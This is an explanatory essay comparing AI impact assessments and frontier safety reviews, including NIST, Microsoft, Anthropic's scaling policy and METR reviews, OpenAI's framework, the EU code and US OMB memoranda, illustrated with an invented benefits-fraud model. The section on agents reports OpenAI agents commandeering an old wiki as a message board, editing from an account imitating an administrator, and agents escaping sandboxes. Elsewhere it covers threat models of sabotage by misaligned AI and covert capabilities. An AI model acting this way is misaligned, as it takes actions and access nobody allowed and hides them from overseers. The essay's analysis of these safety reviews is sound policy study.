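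An organisation considers impacts on people mainly in Map, where it describes how likely and how large each benefit or harm is. It uses evidence such as past uses of similar systems, incident reports, and feedback from people outside the development team. By the end of Map, it should know enough to make a first decision about whether to proceed. Most of the specialised checks are in Measure, which has separate outcomes for safety, privacy and fairness.

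The benefits agency would identify the loss of six weeks' income in Map and calculate the difference between 8% and 4.25% in Measure. In Manage, it would decide whether to change the payment rule, change the model or abandon the project. The order is similar to Microsoft's, and Microsoft now organises its work around NIST's four functions.

NIST's framework does not require a single document called an impact assessment, so an organisation could follow it while spreading the work across several files. This makes the framework easy to adopt, but someone who wants to know why the agency accepted the payment stop might have to piece the answer together from five files.

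### Can companies review themselves?

The obvious criticism of all these schemes is that the company assesses its own work. Microsoft chooses the reviewers, its teams set most of their own targets, and it earns money when the product launches. Publishing the number of reviews doesn't resolve this criticism, because outsiders cannot tell how many products the 450 Sensitive Use reviews changed.

There is some evidence that the reviews can stop AI applications. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's statement that it declined to build certain applications, including real-time facial recognition for a police department in California. When it announced the 2022 standard, Microsoft (2022) also said that it would carefully analyse any system that claims to infer people's emotions. At about the same time, it withdrew emotion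 recognition from its public face-analysis service. Outsiders could check that decision because the feature became unavailable to new customers. The police case depends on Microsoft's word, and the company has more reason to publicise a refusal than an embarrassing approval.

The best argument for keeping assessments confidential is that people write more honestly when they do not expect strangers to read their work. Microsoft asks teams to think like a hacker and to imagine a very negative news story about their system. Few product managers would do this well if a journalist could read the result before launch. An early assessment may also reveal plans to competitors, or describe dangers that the team later removes. If a company had to publish every draft, its teams would probably write down only the milder possibilities and discuss the worst ones in meetings.

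However, keeping a document inside the company does not fully protect its authors, because a court may order the company to hand it over. Selbst expected lawyers to discourage frank records for this reason. Microsoft's standard tells teams to consult a lawyer about how to handle and document fairness trade-offs, and to follow legal guidance when they describe a system's benefits. The assessments are therefore somewhat less candid, even though Microsoft does not publish them.

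The argument is also much stronger before launch than after. A company could do roughly what Canadian departments do, keeping early drafts private and publishing a summary with the product. The summary would cover the intended uses, the people the company expected to affect, the harms that remained, and who approved them. It could leave out security details and trade secrets.

Microsoft already publishes some of this information. Its standard requires teams to tell customers about limitations, unsupported uses and remaining differences between groups. According to the 2026 report, the company has published 20 documents with this information for its applications and platforms since January 2026. They are written for people deciding whether and how to use a product. An honest claimant whose payments have stopped would want to know whether anyone had considered this possibility before the launch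 and why they thought it was acceptable. Companies do not usually publish that part of the assessment.

Outside reviewers could read the confidential version. Microsoft already does something similar for safety. Over the past year it worked with ten firms that specialise in AI risk and red teaming, and eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe dangers such as biological weapons. It also commissioned two human rights impact assessments of AI, in 2018 and 2024, but these covered the technology broadly and could not replace a review of each sensitive product.

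A regulator could also do this job, as California's can when it demands a company's full risk assessment. In the benefits case, it could ask for both the developer's file and the agency's. The developer's file would describe a tool for choosing claims to investigate, while the agency's would describe a system for stopping payments. A regulator with both files would have a good chance of noticing that nobody had tested the model for stopping payments.

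## From 2023: safety reviews of general-purpose models

Canada's questionnaire, New York's audits and Microsoft's template all start from a specific use. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, don't fit this approach well. The same model can write software, summarise a medical file and answer questions about chemistry, and when its developer finishes training it, nobody knows everything people will use it for.

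In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a policy for reviewing whether the model itself could contribute to a catastrophe. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Other developers followed with their own frontier safety frameworks, as these policies are called, and the EU has put a similar procedure into a code of practice.

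### Two kinds of safety review

In an engineering safety review, the reviewer knows in advance what job the product is meant to do and looks for ways it could fail at it. Microsoft's reliability and safety goals mostly work this way, as does much of the testing that US agencies must do before deploying AI.

A capability review looks for dangerous things a model can do, whether or not anyone built it to do them. For example, a model that gives clear and correct instructions for making a nerve agent is working well in the engineering sense, but it is dangerous for that reason. These reviews also examine how the model behaves, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it, because a capable model could do damage without a malicious user.

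Results from either kind of review are little help in judging what the other covers. A model's error rate on old benefit claims can indicate how often it would wrongly flag an honest claimant, but not whether it could help with a cyberattack, which requires a separate test of hacking skill. A buyer who hears that a model "passed its safety tests" therefore needs to ask which kind of tests they were.

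### How a capability review works

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It starts by naming "catastrophic" harms, by which Anthropic means harms on the scale of threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For each harm, it then sets a threshold, a level of capability or reliance at which the harm becomes plausible enough to call for stronger safeguards.

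| Severe harm | Threshold | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | AI could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use one | Filters on dangerous requests, vetting of exempt users, rewards for finding ways around the filters, security against theft of the model |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | AI could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | At least the same protections, covering more kinds of request |
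| Sabotage by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) | Organisations rely heavily on AI that has access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge | Reporting on the models' capabilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors them |
| Automated research | AI could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of behaviour, outside review |

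Only the last threshold includes numbers. For now, Anthropic applies it only to AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

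The other thresholds depend on words like "significantly". Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests would settle whether a model has crossed such a threshold, and asks developers for a strong argument instead.

The developer then tests the model and reports the results in a system card, a document that accompanies each new model. Outsiders sometimes contribute. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

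Tests can also become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability. If two models get nearly full marks, the test can't show how much more dangerous the second one is.

Developers therefore have to argue from other evidence. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in eight claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is especially important because not having seen any sabotage is reassuring only if the company would have noticed it.

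OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" model could open up new ones. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development for a Critical one. Requiring safeguards during development is sensible because a thief could copy a dangerous model before its release. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical threshold.

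On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a model called Astra. It slowed the release, which has since gone ahead. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds it had imagined years earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

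The last step is the decision. According to The Decoder, an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI makes recommendations and management decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body overseeing the company's mission. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve it.

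Anthropic added that provision after it changed its mind about acting alone. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3, from February 2026, turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would determine how fast the industry moved. GovAI thought admitting this was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

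### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties apply either way.

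The steps are similar to Anthropic's. A signatory writes a safety framework, identifies and analyses systemic risks, and compares them with criteria for acceptable risk that it set beforehand. It adds safeguards and sends a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. A regulator therefore sees the reasoning, which a voluntary policy does not guarantee.

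Signatories to the code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and dealt with it through other rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices correspond to the code and to a California law on frontier AI.

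The code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. It notes that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. Splitting the jobs should make it less likely that the person who wants to launch the model is the only one who checks it.

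### A risk report and its outside review

Each system card covers one model. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones, which adds a description of the safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risks from sabotage and known types of weapon as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new types of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, because the work kept the company in a position to do various useful things.

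In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions had problems. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

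METR found a bigger gap in the argument. Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI could do all of the research, but not the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before then.

On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published a second version of its review to cover the changes.

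The gap mattered within months. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put the figure just below two and added that it could plausibly be higher. When the threshold is exactly two, a small difference like this matters, much as a single mitigation point can in Canada.

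METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by November.

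Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of the August report, was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication, but it made no redactions.

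Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for one at any time. The reviews so far have still given the public a qualified outsider's account of where the company's reasoning was weak, which Microsoft's Sensitive Use reviews do not provide.

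### Where the two reviews disagree

The benefits agency's fraud model is probably far too limited to fall under any frontier safety framework. But the software company could have built it on a general-purpose model that reads whole claim files. If that model's developer tested it and found that it couldn't give meaningful help with weapons, sabotage or automated research, the developer would be right to pass it.

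The agency then uses the model for its six-week payment stops. An impact assessment should lead the agency to reject this use, or at least to change the payment rule. The developer could not have found the problem in its capability review, because it may never have heard of the agency. Even if it had, leaving 4,000 honest households without income falls far short of Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. Anthropic says that catastrophic risks are not the only important ones, and that it handles others elsewhere. The agency would be at fault if it treated a system card as an impact assessment.

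An impact assessment can also approve a use of a model that would fail a capability review. Suppose the agency wants to translate its leaflets into twelve languages with a new model, and a professional translator will check every leaflet. An impact assessment would probably find faster translations, few risks to readers and perhaps less work for translators, and approve the use. But if the model could also plan and carry out attacks on power grids, it would fail a capability review, because other customers or a thief could use it for that. The agency's assessor has no reason to test a translation model for hacking ability, and probably wouldn't know how.

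Capability reviews do consider use to some extent. The scenario "a small group with basic training makes a weapon" includes a user and a purpose, much like an assessment based on Microsoft's template. But the developer picks such scenarios for their severity, while an impact assessor starts with what a real organisation plans to do.

Developers have good reason to concentrate on rare disasters, because a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths. But nobody can measure that chance, so a reviewer writes "very low" and other experts argue about whether the evidence supports it. The 4,000 honest claimants, by contrast, can be counted and interviewed after a few months.

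The two reviews also differ in the benefits they count. The agency's assessment counts the extra fraud the model catches. Anthropic weighs catastrophic risk against the good that comes from its being a leading AI company, a benefit that is much harder for an outsider to check.

The EU's code narrows the gap slightly, because providers following it should also consider risks to fundamental rights, beyond the four compulsory risks. If a hundred agencies built fraud tools on the same model and the model made all of them unfair to Group X, the provider might have to treat that as a systemic risk, but each agency would still be responsible for its own payment rule.

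### Agents and the limits of a described use

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Agents are difficult for impact assessments because the assessor needs to know what the system will do to work out whom it will affect. The fraud model either flags a claim or doesn't, while an agent told to investigate suspicious claims could take thousands of different actions, and the description of the use might mention none of them.

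For example, the agent might email a claimant's landlord to confirm an address. The landlord would then know, or guess, that the claimant was under investigation. An assessor who had described the use as "checking claims for fraud" could easily have missed this.

A real incident in 2026 went much further beyond the task. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. They made some edits from an account whose name imitated an administrator's. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. An assessor working from a description of those tasks would not have listed the wiki's administrator among the people affected.

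One reply is that the assessor should examine what the agent can access as well as what it is for. In *The FRIA is coming*, an October 2026 article about the EU's new fundamental rights assessments, Kumar observes that organisations can usually describe their model, vendor and intended use. They are much less sure whether the system can read email or personnel files, or combine information from several places. Kumar argues that these permissions often matter more than the model's design.

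The same approach works for actions. An assessor can't list everything an investigating agent might do, but can list the accounts and tools it has. If it can't send email, it can't tip off the landlord that way. If it can read the payment system but not change it, only a person can stop a payment. These limits apply however the agent does its task, and the agency can reopen the assessment whenever someone asks for a new permission.

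This is a good answer for an agent that works inside a few of the agency's own databases. It is weaker for an agent with open access to the web, since that single permission covers a very wide range of actions and people. Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. An agent that can read both medical records and job histories might infer why someone stopped working, even if neither file gives the reason.

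A list of permissions also describes only what an agent is supposed to reach. Moody counts three major incidents in 2026 in which agents got out of the software "sandboxes" meant to contain them. The benefits agency could write an excellent assessment of an agent without email access and still be wrong about the landlord. A safety reviewer has to try to break the limits before the agency relies on them.

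## 2024 to 2025: the US federal requirement

US federal agencies must test any AI that could seriously affect people, and they must separately write an impact assessment of how they plan to use it. Both rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal management. OMB issued the first version, memorandum M-24-10, in March 2024 under President Biden and replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 under President Trump.

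Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which can rewrite their own safety policies, an agency can't rewrite an OMB memorandum, although a new administration can. The memoranda cover nearly the whole executive branch but not national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the rules on managing risk.

### The 2024 memorandum

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined two categories of AI that needed extra care. AI was "rights-impacting" if it served as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Some uses, such as medical diagnosis, fell into both categories.

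Nine practices applied to both categories. One was a three-part impact assessment covering the purpose and expected benefit, the risks, and the quality of the data. The agency had to identify who the system would affect most and how it could fail. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI.

Six more practices applied only to rights-impacting AI. Some of these dealt with discrimination, and essentially added a fairness review to the impact assessment. An agency had to check whether its model could use other information as a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. It also had to test whether the model performed significantly worse for some groups, and reduce any disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias". If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop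 using the AI for decisions.

The test measured performance, such as accuracy and precision, and its results can differ from a comparison of flag rates. Suppose again that 800 of Group X's 1,600 flagged claims were fraudulent, and 200 of Group Y's 3,400. Half of the flags in Group X would be right, but only 6% of those in Group Y. A tester following M-24-10 would report that the invented fraud model was much less reliable for Group Y, even though it flags Group X nearly twice as often.

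### The "principal basis" test

M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". As Vought defined it, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- whether people can get essential services or resources from the government
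- people's health and physical safety
- the safety of the public, or infrastructure the country depends on
- assets of strategic value, such as classified or sensitive information.

An agency therefore has to ask how serious the decision is and how heavily it relies on the AI to make it. The benefits agency relies completely on its model to decide when to stop a payment, because a flag stops the payment before anyone has looked at the claim.

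M-25-21 doesn't define "principal basis". The phrase "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one, so an AI system's flag could count even if staff also considered other evidence. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But a footnote allows for AI that plays some part in a serious decision without being a principal basis for it.

The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies should presume are high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, the movement of robots that could injure people, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, federal hiring, and detecting fraud in government services.

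The presumption is narrower in M-25-21 than in M-24-10, which applied it to AI used to "control or significantly influence" the listed activities. M-25-21 limits it to AI that is a principal basis for a decision, so an agency has to settle part of the question of whether its AI is high-impact before the presumption applies.

An agency can also decide that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. An "appropriate agency official" notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency publishes a summary of the decision and its justification. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision at any time, and must give it to OMB on request. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could make this decision, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

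In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal staffing, concluded that AI used to evaluate applicants is not high-impact in most instances, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* gives agencies model wording for such determinations. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review provides the justification for the decision.

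Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought the guidance was generally a positive step but objected to this part. An AI that summarises and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets the job, but the agency may not have to apply any of the safeguards.

Under OPM's reasoning, the fraud model could fall outside the high-impact category if an investigator reviewed each flagged claim before the agency stopped payment. That might be fair, because an investigator who checked the evidence carefully would spare many of the 4,000 honest claimants. But reviewing 5,000 files at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours, and a rushed investigator might approve every flag. The agency could find out by counting how often investigators overrule the model. Since four in five flags are wrong, a low count would suggest that investigators weren't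 checking the evidence properly. However, monitoring is one of the practices the agency would no longer have to follow.

### The seven parts of the assessment

An agency must complete the assessment before it deploys high-impact AI, and update it periodically. The benefits agency's version might look like this:

| Part | What the agency documents | The benefits agency's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit | What the AI is for, and how it compares with the existing process | Finds 1,000 frauds a year; the agency adds how many its investigators found without the model, and how many honest people they delayed |
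| Data and model quality | Where the data came from, whether it suits the purpose, and what it contains about legally protected groups | Old investigation files, which reflect whom investigators used to pick; four in five flags are wrong |
| Potential impacts | Effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigations | Honest claimants come under suspicion, and Group X more often; staff will explain each flag and hear objections |
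| Reassessment | A schedule, and what happens after a significant modification | Every six months, and before any change to the six-week payment stop |
| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | Software and 5,000 investigations, against the money saved on 1,000 frauds |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | The reviewer asks why payment stops before anyone opens the file |
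| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person accepting the risk | The head of the fraud programme signs |

The first part compares the model only with what the agency did before, which the facts of the invented case leave out. Under M-24-10, agencies that couldn't measure a benefit were expected to show that AI suited the task better than "alternative strategies". The benefits agency could complete M-25-21's comparison without considering whether to keep the model and continue paying people while it investigates.

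The third part has a more serious gap. It lists privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and six weeks without income is not obviously any of these. The fraud model counts as high-impact partly because it affects access to government services, but that access isn't on the list of impacts to document. The agency must also cover the effects of "using or not using AI", where a conscientious assessor would include unpaid rent, but others could write only about data protection and discrimination. M-24-10 made that omission harder by requiring agencies to identify the people most affected.

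Costs are counted with a similar bias. "Direct costs" most naturally means the agency's own costs, which would include the price of the software but probably not a claimant's late fees.

The value of the last two parts, the review and the risk acceptance, depends on who does them. The person accepting the risk doesn't have to answer the reviewer's comments or follow them. M-25-21 also tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the programme's results. These people know the programme well, but the head of a fraud programme may be judged on how much fraud it catches, and has less reason to worry about whether people wrongly suspected of fraud can pay their rent. Canada instead requires more senior approval as the impact level rises.

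### Testing, monitoring and existing reviews

The assessment is one of seven minimum practices. The other six are testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards, training for the AI's operators, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. OMB intended each practice to work independently, so an agency must still test the AI even if its assessment is thorough.

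Pre-deployment testing has to reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. The benefits agency could run the model on old claims whose outcomes it knows. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can submit claims to it and see which ones it flags, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. Testing would show that four in five flags are wrong, but not whether it is acceptable to stop someone's income because of a flag. The assessor has to consider that question, preferably after seeing the test results.

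M-24-10 required the independent evaluator to see both the test results and the impact assessment. Under M-25-21, the reviewer looks for gaps in the assessment, but the memo doesn't expressly require them to see the test results. Without those results, a reviewer might not realise how many honest people would lose their payments from the agency.

Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for worsening performance, security problems and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law, including any caused by a change in how the agency uses the AI. For example, a new benefit rule might make thousands of ordinary claims look unusual. The old test results would still be accurate for the old claims, and the assessment would still describe the intended use correctly, but many more honest claimants would lose their payments.

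Agencies must still complete a PIA where the law requires one, and must still authorise their information systems before operating them, under OMB's general rules on managing information. Vought specified that accepting the risk of an AI use is separate from this authorisation, so the benefits agency could have a secure, authorised computer system and still lack permission to use the fraud model on it.

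### Privacy inside and outside the definition of risk

Memorandum M-25-21 requires the assessment to document potential impacts on the public's privacy, but its definition of "risks from the use of AI" excludes risks to the "privacy, security, and confidentiality" of the data used to train a model or as input to it.

These provisions can be reconciled, because the definition covers what happens when an agency acts on an AI's output. If the fraud model flags a claimant and staff in other departments learn of it, the use of the model has affected that person's privacy, and the assessment should cover it. If a hacker steals the claim records that the model reads, the harm is to the input data, which the PIA and the security authorisation are supposed to deal with.

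The boundary is harder to draw when a model reveals something about its own data. Suppose an employee could work out from the pattern of flags that a particular claimant had a history of mental illness. The definition excludes disclosures of input data, but this one would happen through the output. Vought tells agencies to assess whether models might reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them, but in a section on data sharing, well away from the impact assessment. A privacy officer and an AI assessor could each reasonably assume the other had dealt with the risk.

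M-24-10 had the same exclusion. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) offer two explanations for why it did not focus on privacy. The first is that some officials believed the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient, which made new privacy rules hard to justify. The second is that OMB's structure may have mattered, because its privacy staff work in a different office from the one that led the AI work. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House, so the first explanation draws on some inside knowledge, although Friedler and Selbst describe it as anecdotal.

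### Waivers, pilots and shutting systems down

Even when an agency accepts that its AI is high-impact, its Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the required practices for a specific use. The officer must first find in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency publishes a summary of the waiver.

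The benefits agency might seek a waiver from the public feedback requirement on the grounds that discussing the model would help fraudsters evade it. It would have a harder time arguing that an impact assessment, which is an internal document, would impede its operations.

Exempting an AI use from all seven practices takes less work than waiving one of them. A waiver needs the Chief AI Officer's personal decision and a yearly check. A determination that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't high-impact removes all seven practices, and a less senior official can make it by notifying the Chief AI Officer. The two have different justifications, since a determination is supposed to mean that the practices were never needed, but an agency in a hurry has a clear reason to prefer the determination.

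Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. When possible, people must be able to opt in or out, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. M-25-21 doesn't define "limited". If the benefits agency tried its model on a tenth of its claims for a year, the pilot would flag 500 claims and leave 400 honest people unpaid for six weeks. The agency could not realistically let people suspected of fraud opt out. In Canada, a pilot like this would need an assessment.

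A pilot could also be the best way to prepare an assessment. If the agency flagged claims for three months but kept paying them, it would learn how often the model was wrong without cutting off anyone's payments.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI part of the system. The benefits agency would have to switch off the flags but could keep processing claims on the same computers.

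The rule is strong as written because it makes the assessment a condition of using the AI. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public. Local groups could take the Forest Service to court over its environmental statement for the ski resort, but a claimant whose payment stopped could not sue under M-25-21 and would have to rely on OMB or the agency itself to enforce it.

### What changed between the two memoranda

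| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Minimum practices | Nine for both categories, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Impact assessment | Three parts | Seven parts |
| Weighing the result | Agency should not use AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | No such rule, but an official signs to accept the risk |
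| Discrimination | Separate tests; agency must reduce harmful bias as well as unlawful discrimination | Part of the assessment and monitoring, with the emphasis on unlawful discrimination |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Required | Not required |
| Opting out | Required where practicable, but not for fraud detection | Not required, except where possible in pilots |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
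| The public | Agency must consult affected communities | Agency must offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under conditions |
| AI that does not comply | Stop, unless the agency has a waiver or an extension of up to a year | Stop, unless the agency has a waiver |

Losing notice probably matters most to the benefits agency's claimants. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. M-25-21 keeps the appeal but drops the notice. An honest claimant could still ask a person to review the stopped payment, but might never learn that a model had caused the stop, and so might not know what to dispute. Losing the opt-out doesn't affect these claimants, because the opt-out never applied to systems used only to detect fraud.

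The change on discrimination depends on what counts as unlawful. Friedler and Selbst note that in 2025 President Trump declared "disparate impact" liability, under which a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them, unconstitutional. They think he misstated the law. In July 2026, OPM removed the federal guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule, from its regulations. The Justice Department had concluded that the guidelines were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions through disparate impact liability.

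An official at the benefits agency who accepted this view could record that the two groups were flagged at different rates and conclude that no mitigation was needed because nobody had meant to treat Group X differently. M-24-10 would have required the agency to reduce a disparity that caused harmful bias, even if the disparity was legal.

### Supporters and critics

The Trump administration presented M-25-21 as a break with past policy. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the government would stop imposing unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions on AI but maintain strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Chief AI Officers would become "change agents and AI advocates".

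There is a reasonable case for fewer rules. An agency that spends months assessing a harmless tool has less time for a dangerous one, and keeping the old process can also hurt people. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM complains that federal hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies were avoiding useful AI because they read the high-impact standard too cautiously. A single category with seven practices is also easier to follow than two categories with fifteen.

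Many outside readers noticed how little had changed. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) argued that agencies' existing work on AI governance would remain worthwhile. It wrongly described the requirement to publish waivers as new, but M-24-10 also had that requirement, which strengthens its case for continuity. In *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Anex-Ries similarly called the new policy a "refinement and iteration" of the old one. FedScoop reported in April 2025 that Anex-Ries was more worried that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, might not follow it.

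Ellen Goodman, a law professor, saw a much sharper break. Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, wrote that equity, bias and the requirement to follow NIST's risk framework had all been dropped, and expected agencies to concentrate on cost and effectiveness. But the article is mainly about a companion memorandum on buying AI, so it is weaker evidence about the impact assessment, which was kept and gained four parts.

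Friedler and Selbst compared the texts most closely. They found the continuity more striking than the changes, but thought OMB had deliberately weakened the protections against discrimination. They were less sure of the reasons for other cuts. M-25-21 has about 9,700 words, compared with 14,700 in M-24-10, and OMB may have thought agencies no longer needed some of the detail after a year's practice. OMB could have cut the phrase about alternative strategies for this reason, or because the administration no longer wanted agencies to prove that AI was the better choice.

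The requirement's wording may matter less than how seriously each agency takes it. Friedler and Selbst looked at what agencies reported for 2024, when the stricter memorandum was in force. The Department of Veterans Affairs obtained extensions for almost all of its 145 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, but the assessments it completed were thoughtful. For a model that predicts suicide risk, it warned that doctors might rely on the score too much and admitted that the model was becoming less accurate. The Justice Department had 140 such uses and asked for no extensions. Under key risks, it wrote "None" for every system it was required to assess, including an acoustic gunshot detector known to raise false alarms.

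## September 2025 to 2026: agency compliance plans and the first deadline

By 30 September 2025, US agencies had to publish a compliance plan explaining how they would follow memorandum M-25-21. By 3 April 2026, they had to have the memorandum's minimum practices, including the impact assessment, in place for their high-impact AI, or stop using it. The Justice Department was late for both deadlines.

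### What a compliance plan contains

According to *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Epley, 2025), written for the Commerce Department, an agency either publishes a plan or states in writing that it does not use, and does not expect to use, the AI the memorandum covers.

Most plans have the same three parts. The first covers barriers to using AI, the sharing of code and data, and hiring. The second covers the agency's AI board, its internal policies and its use case inventory. Only the third has much to do with impact assessments. It explains how the agency identifies high-impact AI, handles waivers, and shuts down uses that don't comply.

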